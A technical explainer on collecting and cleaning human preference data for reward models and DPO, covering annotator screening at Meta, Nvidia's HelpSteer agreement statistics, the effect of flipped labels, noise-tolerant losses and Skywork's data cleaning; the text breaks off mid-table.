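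Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't been trained on the current chat model's responses, though they cited earlier research for this rather than their own measurements. They therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest chat model before each round of tuning. Better reward models produced better chat models, whose responses then went to the annotators. The team used this process to train five successive versions of the chat model with reinforcement learning.

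The team also used the weekly batches for testing. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to check the reward model on recent responses as well as old ones. When a new chat model was ready, annotators compared its responses with the previous version's. This showed, at no extra cost, whether the new model was better on prompts that neither model had seen.

The final collection contained 1,418,091 comparisons. Responses averaged 234 tokens, compared with 88 in a public helpfulness dataset from Anthropic. Even at this size, adding data was still making the reward models more accurate.

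Meta repeated the cycle six times for Llama 3, with harder prompts as the model improved. After each round, the Llama team gave annotators several models to compare, which were trained on different data and sometimes had different strengths. To collect better annotations for code and for languages other than English, the team also trained two specialist models by continuing pretraining from an intermediate point, one mostly on code and the other mostly on those languages. A Thai speaker's comparison can be more useful when both answers are in fluent Thai than when both are clumsy.

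Most of the resulting comparisons were general English conversation:

| Type of comparison | Share of all comparisons | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 36 | 271 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 114 | 463 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 47 | 130 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 77 | 421 |

Reasoning and tool use made up less than 6% of the comparisons but 21% of the SFT examples. One likely reason is that the team could often check a mathematical answer against a known result, which made human comparison less necessary. But in its April 2024 announcement, Meta credited preference rankings with improving reasoning and coding in particular. If the mix was similar then, either a small part of the data had a large effect or comparisons of ordinary conversation also improved reasoning, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

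### Screening annotators

To work on Llama 2, candidates had to pass four tests, which Touvron and colleagues describe in detail:

| Test | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on grammar, then an average of 4 on the other two parts |
| Judgement | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
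| Grading | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

The grading test uses gold items, tasks whose answers the developer has settled in advance. Members of Meta's team answered the 31 questions first, and candidates passed if they matched the team's answers on at least 27. Gold items are easy to mark, and a developer can also mix them into ordinary work to find annotators who have stopped paying attention. Touvron and colleagues describe using them only as an entrance test.

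A gold item measures how well an annotator agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. If Meta's team slightly favoured longer answers, the test would select annotators who also favour them, and all of them would look reliable. The developer may want this, since guidelines are meant to make annotators apply its standards instead of their own. But annotators can pass the test even if those standards differ from what users want.

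After screening, experienced content managers reviewed annotations before Meta used them. They approved good ones, corrected small faults, and sent the rest back with written feedback. Their checklist covered whether the text followed the prompt, fitted the earlier conversation, and was free of spelling mistakes. This kind of review suits written answers better than rankings, because to check a ranking the reviewer has to read both responses and judge them again, which takes about as long as the original annotation.

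For Llama 3, Meta describes a process of quality analysis and human evaluation that gave annotators systematic feedback, but it doesn't list the steps.

### Several judgements per item at Nvidia

A developer can check rankings by routinely collecting a second judgement of each one. Nvidia moved to this approach over several datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), only one annotator rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia used about 200 annotators in the United States, who took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

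*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) required at least three annotators per response. If their helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average. To reduce annotators' mental effort, the team also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two. Each annotator rated the two one after the other. An annotator who has given a mediocre answer a 4 will notice the problem when a much better one follows.

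Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators for the work. They were fluent in English but had no expertise in programming, so the team removed prompts that contained code or languages other than English.

Annotators on the same project also stated which response they preferred, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) later published these preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both responses, the annotator chose a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero because Nvidia, like Meta, wanted to prevent neutral answers, though annotators could mark both responses as too bad to compare.

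The direct comparison added information that the separate ratings had missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Nvidia also found that annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first, in 41.6% of tasks compared with 36.5%. Either the better models had supplied the second response more often or people tended to favour what they had read last.

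Annotators also wrote down the reasons for their preferences, which a reviewer can use to tell a misreading from a difference in taste. If an annotator prefers response B because "it explains where the salt comes from", the reviewer knows the annotator believed the story about the fish.

Training reward models on the reasons, however, did not make them more accurate in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. The full version, which learned to write out a reason before naming the better response, chose correctly 88.1% of the time on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better response. A version that learned only to name the better response reached 90.0%, and conventional reward models reached between 91.5% and 94.1%.

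Nvidia used specialists for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collecting preferences on 40,476 items from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The prompts and responses came from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project on training models to comment on and edit each other's answers. The two responses to each prompt came from different models, out of 17 in total.

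General prompts make up 46% of the dataset. Another 12% concern science, engineering and mathematics, and annotators needed a relevant degree to judge them. Code prompts make up 22%, and their annotators needed experience as software engineers. Fluent speakers judged the remaining 20%, which are in 13 languages. The guidelines also differed. Annotators had to consider comments and style in code, and to mark down responses in the wrong language. All annotators were allowed to look things up online but not to use language models.

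### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

When several people judge the same items, researchers can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. If they compare the same 100 pairs of responses and choose the same response in 75 of them, raw agreement is 75%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random would agree on about 50 pairs.

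Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 75% observed and 50% expected, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over chance.

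Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of responses as safe. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. When annotators rank two responses shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 50%.

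Agreement also gives a rough idea of accuracy. If two annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 75% agreement implies that each is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 94% of the time, and a majority of five about 98%. This gain in accuracy is a reason to pay several people to judge each pair, although the same money could buy single judgements on three to five times as many pairs.

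The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes. If all of them are impressed by confident writing, they will often agree on the wrong ranking, so kappa would be high and a majority vote would not correct the error.

Nvidia's researchers used a weighted form of kappa because their labels have an order. It penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1, which is reasonable for ratings. But it penalizes a disagreement between −1 and 1 no more than one between −3 and −1, even though the annotators disagree about which response is better only in the first case. A reward model trained on chosen and rejected responses depends on which response the annotators judged better.

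Touvron and colleagues measured agreement in the human evaluation of the finished Llama 2 models, where three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and was lowest when the two models were closely matched. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's, but they also show that people often disagree about which of two good answers is better.

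### How filtering raises agreement

Nvidia reported agreement at several stages of the work on HelpSteer2:

| Labels | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | First annotations | 0.465 |
| Helpfulness ratings | After improvements to the process | 0.706 |
| Helpfulness ratings | After removing items with wide disagreement | 0.791 |
| Preferences | Before filtering | 0.489 |
| Preferences | After removing outliers and items with wide disagreement | 0.843 |
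| Preferences | After removing items with no clear winner | 0.878 |

Some of the improvement in the ratings came from better work. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the instructions are unclear. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and removed annotators who seemed untrustworthy or regularly disagreed with others. Some of the improvement also came from selection, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most. By the end, they and Scale AI had discarded about half of all annotations.

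Wang and colleagues kept the three closest preference labels for each pair of responses and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so that pair was dropped. For the other pairs, the team averaged the three labels and rounded the result. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs rounded to 0, and the team excluded them from training, which left 7,118 pairs.

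This procedure would raise kappa even if the annotators had learned nothing, because it removes disagreement before measuring agreement. If people chose labels at random, about 28% of pairs with three labels would pass the test for wide disagreement, as would 67% of pairs with four labels.

Every pair with five valid labels passes. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five labels must favor the same response, and labels that favor the same response are never more than 2 points apart. If two annotators choose −3 and the others choose 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records that Response 2 is better, although two of the five annotators thought Response 1 was much better. Extra labels can correct a careless mistake, but under this rule they can also hide a real difference of opinion.

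The unfiltered figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how closely two people would agree on a new pair, because the final 0.878 describes only the labels kept after filtering. Wang and colleagues used the same rule in HelpSteer3-Preference and reported a kappa of 0.89 after filtering. They attributed this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, so the contribution of the specialists alone is unknown.

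Higher agreement is useful only if it leads to better models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama 3 70B base on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, scored 88.8%. The models trained on two older datasets, Open Assistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, scored 79.1% and 73.9%, and the model trained on the first HelpSteer scored 66.1%.

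The ranking is consistent with the idea that careful checking improves preference data, but HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and responses from stronger models. It also scored slightly lower than the first HelpSteer on an optional part of the benchmark built from older preference datasets (66.5% versus 67.7%). A cleaner test would be to train one reward model on HelpSteer2's first annotations and another on the checked ones, using the same responses.

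### Differences between vendors

Developers usually hire annotators through vendors, and the choice of vendor can affect the labels. Meta noticed differences between vendors in the example answers for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues later described one in a preference dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's annotators judged the general, scientific and coding parts, and most of their labels were near −2 or 2. A second company, Translated, handled the multilingual part, where labels were most common near 0.

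Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. Comparing all of Nvidia's preference data helps to test both ideas:

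| Data | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3: general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3: code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3: multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

The vendor alone doesn't explain the firmer labels, because Scale AI's annotators gave mostly mild preferences in HelpSteer2. The source of the prompts doesn't explain them either, because the code prompts also came from ShareGPT and still produced firm labels. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the projects, or code may produce clearer winners. Asking both vendors to label the same few hundred pairs would help separate these possibilities.

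This difference matters when a developer filters by strength of preference, as the Llama team did when it dropped weaker preferences. Applying that rule to these two vendors' data would discard a larger share of the multilingual data, even if the vendors differed only because Translated's annotators stated their preferences more cautiously.

### What developers leave unpublished

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues complained that Meta had disclosed little about its preference data beyond its size, which was over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million examples of all kinds for Llama 3. The criticism was slightly unfair in the case of Llama 2, because Meta had also published the annotation procedure and the tests annotators had to pass. A month later, the Llama 3 paper described the mix of comparisons and the editing step.

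The Llama team gives the share of each type of comparison but not the total number of comparisons. Neither Llama paper states how many people judged each training comparison or how many comparisons the reviewers rejected. Touvron and colleagues mention that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different, but they don't give the rates. Meta has not released the comparisons, so outside researchers can't calculate agreement as they can with Nvidia's public datasets.

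These gaps make Meta's claim about quality assurance hard to interpret. Nvidia's checks raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filtering. Meta's several rounds of quality assurance may have raised agreement by a similar amount or by much less, but Meta has published no before-and-after figures.

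## What wrong or weak rankings do to training, and how they are filtered

Checking annotators' work reduces wrong labels in a preference dataset but does not eliminate them. The effect of the remaining errors depends mostly on whether they are random.

### How random flips shrink the score gap

Suppose careful judges would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and lapses of attention flip a share $e$ of the labels. A label then favours A either because the judge preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or because the judge preferred B and the label flipped. The share of labels that favour A is

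$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this comes to 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74.

The average reward-model loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals $q$. With enough data, a reward model therefore learns a gap of $\log(q/(1-q))$. The flips reduce this gap from $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ with clean labels to $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$.

| True preference for A | Gap with no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
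|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A still scores higher than B as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, but the gap between their scores is a much weaker measure of how much better A is. The gap shrinks most for clear preferences. Without flips, the gaps for a 90% and a 99% preference differ by 2.40, but with 20% flips they differ by only 0.30.

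Rejection sampling uses only the order of the scores, so with unlimited data, randomly flipped labels would not harm it. PPO and DPO also depend on how far apart the scores are. For the 90% preference, flipping 20% of the labels has about the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Real datasets are limited, which makes random flips more harmful. Rearranging the formula gives

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

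*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses the same form to describe people who sometimes pick one of the two responses at random without reading them. Someone who does this for 40% of labels flips 20% of them. The flips pull $q$ towards one half, where chance variation can more easily hide the preference. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect the same preference. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

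### Errors that more data do not remove

Collecting more labels helps only if the errors are independent of what the responses contain. Suppose one pair in ten includes a response whose confident tone misleads annotators, and they label 70% of those pairs wrongly, so that 7% of all labels are wrong. If these errors were spread evenly across all pairs, they would reduce the reward gap for a 90% preference from 2.20 to 1.69. Because they are concentrated on the pairs with a misleading tone, the gap for those pairs becomes −0.66, and the reward model learns to score the worse response higher. More labels with the same bias would only make its estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

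Most research on noisy preferences nevertheless assumes a single flip rate for all pairs. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant training method, justifies this by contrasting preference pairs with ordinary classification, where annotators may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In a preference pair, swapping the two responses turns "the first is better" into "the second is better", so one rate is enough. This argument covers errors that favour one of the two labels, but not errors that favour confident or long responses.

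*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests flipped preference labels, where the chance of a flip depends on the pair of responses. DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, deteriorated fastest as flips increased, while three methods designed for noisy labels held up moderately well. Accuracy fell more sharply on the dataset with larger differences between chosen and rejected responses. This resembles the calculation above, in which flips weakened clear preferences the most.

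### Weak preferences in Llama 2 and Llama 3

A label can also carry little information because the two responses are almost equally good. Touvron and colleagues grouped Llama 2's held-out comparisons by how strongly the annotators had preferred the chosen response. They then counted how often each reward model agreed with the annotators:

| Reward model, on its own test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
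|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

On the closest pairs, both models did little better than guessing. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, because the test counts every disagreement with an annotator as an error by the model. A reward model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would match only 58% of the labels if annotators had reversed 40% of them. GPT-4 matched 58.6% of the helpfulness labels overall, 4.6 points less than Meta's model.

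Close comparisons also became more common as the chat model improved, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply. Average accuracy on new data can therefore fall even if the reward model has not become worse.

Touvron and colleagues tried to use the strength ratings by adding a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right)$$

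The larger of the two versions they tested used a margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest rating. The smaller used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose an annotator rates response A significantly better than response B, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above 3.

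| Helpfulness model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and half a point on average. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes. Touvron and colleagues thought this could be a problem because PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

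For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. With enough data, a reward model can probably learn which differences are clear without a margin, because annotators label clear pairs more consistently. Meta had also discarded all pairs with the two weaker ratings, so the margin could vary between only two levels.

The Llama 2 results suggest why Meta discarded those pairs. A label that a reward model can predict only 55% of the time adds little to its training. In DPO, such a pair can do harm because each update makes the rejected response less probable, even if it is as good as the chosen one. But if close pairs are discarded, the reward model is not trained on fine distinctions, which matter more as the chat model improves. Meta does not report how much discarding them helped.

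### Experiments with known amounts of noise

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by flipping a known share of them and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and answer requests for help. A larger "gold" reward model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled pairs of the small model's responses, and these labels were treated as correct. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training with DPO. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the SFT model it started from.

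Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This steeper decline roughly matches the calculation of how many extra labels a developer needs. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse.

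Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: purely random flips, flips that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, and errors caused by random mistakes in a reward model's scores. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. That result doesn't extend to systematic errors, because none of the three consistently favoured a particular type of wrong answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the experiment with newer models and with GPT-5 as the judge. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets, Anthropic's HH and the TL;DR set of Reddit summaries, which already contained some errors. To test a reward model, they had the SFT model write 20 responses to a prompt, let the reward model pick the best, and compared it with the SFT model's default response. These are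 the win rates with the standard losses:

| Model and dataset | Reward model: 0% / 20% / 40% added flips | DPO: 0% / 20% / 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, HH | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |

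In all eight cases, increasing flips from 20% to 40% did more damage than increasing them from 0% to 20%. For the Llama model, the reward model lost 2 or 3 points at 20% flips, while DPO lost 5 to 8. This would be expected if flips shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order, since picking the best of 20 responses depends only on the order. For the smaller Qwen model, the reward model didn't show the same advantage over DPO. At 40% flips on HH, the response it picked was usually worse than the default one.

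It is hard to say where real datasets lie on these curves. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of the preference labels used in training are wrong, and Wang and colleagues repeat the estimate. But part of this range comes from Llama 2, where the listed error rates of 35.5% and 36.8% are how often Meta's reward models disagreed with its annotators, which is weak evidence of how often the annotators were wrong.

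### Changing the loss

Several methods leave wrong labels in the data and change the loss to reduce the damage those labels do. The simplest, cDPO, treats every label as having a small chance of being wrong. Its loss is a weighted average of the loss for the given label and the loss for the opposite label. Random flips in the data already produce this kind of average, which shrinks the score gap, and cDPO shrinks it further instead of restoring it.

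Wang and colleagues propose a loss called UDPO that does aim to restore the gap. It puts the model's own preference probability through the flip formula before comparing it with the label. Apart from a constant that does not affect training, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log\left[(1-\hat e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \hat e\,\left(1-\sigma(\Delta)\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score gap, chosen minus rejected, and $\hat e$ is the flip rate the developer assumes. If 74% of labels favour A and the developer assumes 20% flips, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the value before the flips.

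UDPO also reduces the effect of surprising labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an annotator clicks on B by mistake when the model already scores A three points higher. The push towards the error has a strength of 0.95 under the standard loss and 0.12 under UDPO with an assumed flip rate of 20%. But when the model is badly wrong, a correct label is just as surprising, and UDPO reduces its effect by the same amount.

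The table gives Wang and colleagues' win rates, averaged over both datasets and all three levels of added flips. IPO aims for a fixed score gap instead of widening the gap without limit, rDPO corrects the loss for an estimated flip rate, and Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is improbable under the model.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| cDPO | 70.7 | 63.6 |
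| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| rDPO | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 |

These gains probably don't come only from tolerance to wrong labels. IPO doesn't model label flips, yet it gained 10 points over DPO with Llama. On the summaries with no added flips, IPO scored 86.5, about the same as the three best methods, while DPO scored 72.2. Standard DPO may have overfitted in these experiments, in which case any loss that limits overfitting would look better. On UltraFeedback, with 8-billion-parameter models, UDPO beat IPO by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen.

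*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, reports that DPO's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 63.63% to 55.23% as the share of flipped preference labels rose from 0 to 40%. Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.22% to 58.83%. That drop was only about one point smaller than DPO's, so most of Dr. DPO's lead at 40% was already there without added noise.

Developers rarely know the true flip rate. Wang and colleagues argue that developers using UDPO can safely overestimate it, but their proof assumes that one response is always better, which leaves out reasonable disagreement. If the true preference for response A is 90% and the true flip rate is 10%, then 82% of labels favour A. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate would need a true preference above 100% to explain that figure, so training would keep widening the gap between the responses without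 limit, treating a genuine minority opinion as noise.

### Removing suspect pairs and annotators

Gao and colleagues also tried removing unreliable pairs, keeping only those for which the gap between the gold reward model's scores implied a clear preference. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the trained model under two of the three kinds of noise. A threshold of 99% left too few pairs and made the model worse. A stronger KL penalty did not generally help, and more dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, was clearly harmful.

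These results support Meta's decision to discard weak preferences, but they probably overstate what a developer can achieve, because the filter used scores from the same model that defined the correct rankings. In practice, developers have to rely on an imperfect reward model or on the annotators' own ratings.

The filter had no effect on purely random flips, because an annotator who isn't paying attention is as likely to mislabel a clear pair as a close one. A developer can still remove such errors by finding the careless annotators. Cai and Li propose doing this for ordinary chatbot users, whom a company cannot easily test with gold items, by showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 60% of the time, a user who picks it about 50% of the time over many comparisons is probably choosing at random. The company has to estimate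 the 60% separately, for example from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts, because otherwise it could not tell a careful user comparing two similar models from a careless user comparing two very different ones.

This method needs many choices from each user, because even 100 random choices will often produce a share 5 points away from 50%. It can also mistake unusual taste for carelessness, such as when a user sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one would look careful.

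Filters like these treat label reliability as a property of the pair or the annotator. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead estimated how training on each pair would affect a particular model's loss on held-out preferences. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by this estimate and continued training on each third separately. The lowest third made the model worse, which suggests that those pairs had wrong or ambiguous labels. The highest third led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. Pairs that helped one model could harm another.

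The full calculation took about 10 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that together took 5 minutes. Training on the 50 to 64% of the data selected this way raised the average win rate by 13.58% compared with training on all of it. Noise-tolerant losses produced gains of similar size, but the experiments used different models and data. A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same noisy labels.

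### Skywork's 40 million pairs

The largest published attempt to clean preference data is Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after cleaning. They used the standard reward-model loss throughout, so their results reflect the data more than the training method.

In the first stage, people and models worked together on about a million pairs. A language model described each pair's task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain, and wrote a short guideline for judging the pair. Annotators then checked a small share of the pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult other language models but had to make the decision themselves.

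The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. For every pair it got wrong, they took eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right they took fewer, down to one when the model was very confident. Several language models, prompted with similar human-labelled examples, then labelled the new pairs by vote. The team repeated this cycle eight times, with most of the labelling going to the kinds of comparison the reward model found difficult.

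The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human review. If the current reward model agreed with a pair's label, the team left the label unchanged; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. The team kept pairs whose original label agreed with the second model and with either the language models or the first reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without new labelling.

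The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to the starting data brought no improvement, while adding cleaned pairs kept raising the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of this early version, about 290,000 pairs, outscored the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

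The errors in the uncleaned pairs were more likely systematic than random, since 12 million more pairs with random errors should have helped at least a little. Language models had labelled much of the public data, and Liu and colleagues found that simply having language models filter it again raised the score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

That difference depended more on the information annotators had than on human judgement alone. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which isn't a clear gain because the sets of pairs used in the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. Annotators who also had the descriptions and guidelines improved it by 1.1 points, and those who had search engines and other tools as well improved it by 3.2.

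Liu and colleagues also reused discarded pairs by reversing their labels. If 70% of the labels in a group are wrong, reversing all of them leaves only 30% wrong. Adding reversed pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. The larger amount of data probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because adding uncleaned pairs had helped so little.

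### From reward-model accuracy to a better chat model

Most of the Skywork results concern reward models, not the chat models trained with them. Touvron and colleagues wrote that, everything else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. They did not test this by training chat models with reward models of different accuracy.

Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which a reward model's RewardBench score was only weakly, and sometimes inversely, related to the performance of the models trained or selected with it. In their own comparison of 31 open reward models, those that scored over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer tests than those that scored about 80. One reward model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and GPT-4o scored 86.7, but they averaged 71.0 and 70.4 over all seven benchmarks.

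A reward model's accuracy on pairs doesn't measure everything that affects training. Randomly flipped preference labels can halve the gaps between its scores without changing the order of any pair, so accuracy stays the same while PPO receives a weaker signal. A reward model that ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but overrates one rare kind of bad response can also lead the chat model to produce that kind more and more often under PPO.

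The noise experiments provide better evidence because they measure the responses that users would see. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels, their reward models picked worse responses, so at least large losses in label quality make the final output worse. It is much less certain that a reward model that gains a few points on a benchmark also improves the chat model.

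## Which pairs of responses a model learns most from

A correctly labeled pair isn't necessarily useful for training. An annotator could rightly prefer a mediocre response to a poor one, or an expert's explanation to the mediocre response, and researchers disagree about which pair would improve a model more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the rejected response matters much less. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between the two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if the model already writes better responses than either.

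Developers should pay for the highest-quality chosen responses they can get if Pan and colleagues are right, but if Geng and colleagues are right, two small models can produce useful pairs very cheaply. Both teams started their main experiments from the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues begin with the exact solution to DPO. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's probabilities satisfy

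$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_c$ is how often response $y$ appears among the chosen responses to prompt $x$, and $p_r$ is how often it appears among the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the solution is $p_c$, so the model learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect responses much better than those.

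Their second argument concerns a form of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained keeps generating new rejected ones. Each update raises the probability of a chosen response and lowers the probability of a response the model has just written. Averaged over everything the model might write, the downward pushes cancel out, because its probabilities sum to one. When $\beta$ is small, the remaining update is almost the same as in SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

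The experiment matched this prediction. On prompts from UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) from 12.7 to 35.8, and this form of DPO raised it to 37.6. On four other benchmarks, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

Pan and colleagues then varied the two responses separately. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model and trained on different combinations:

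| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 65.0 |
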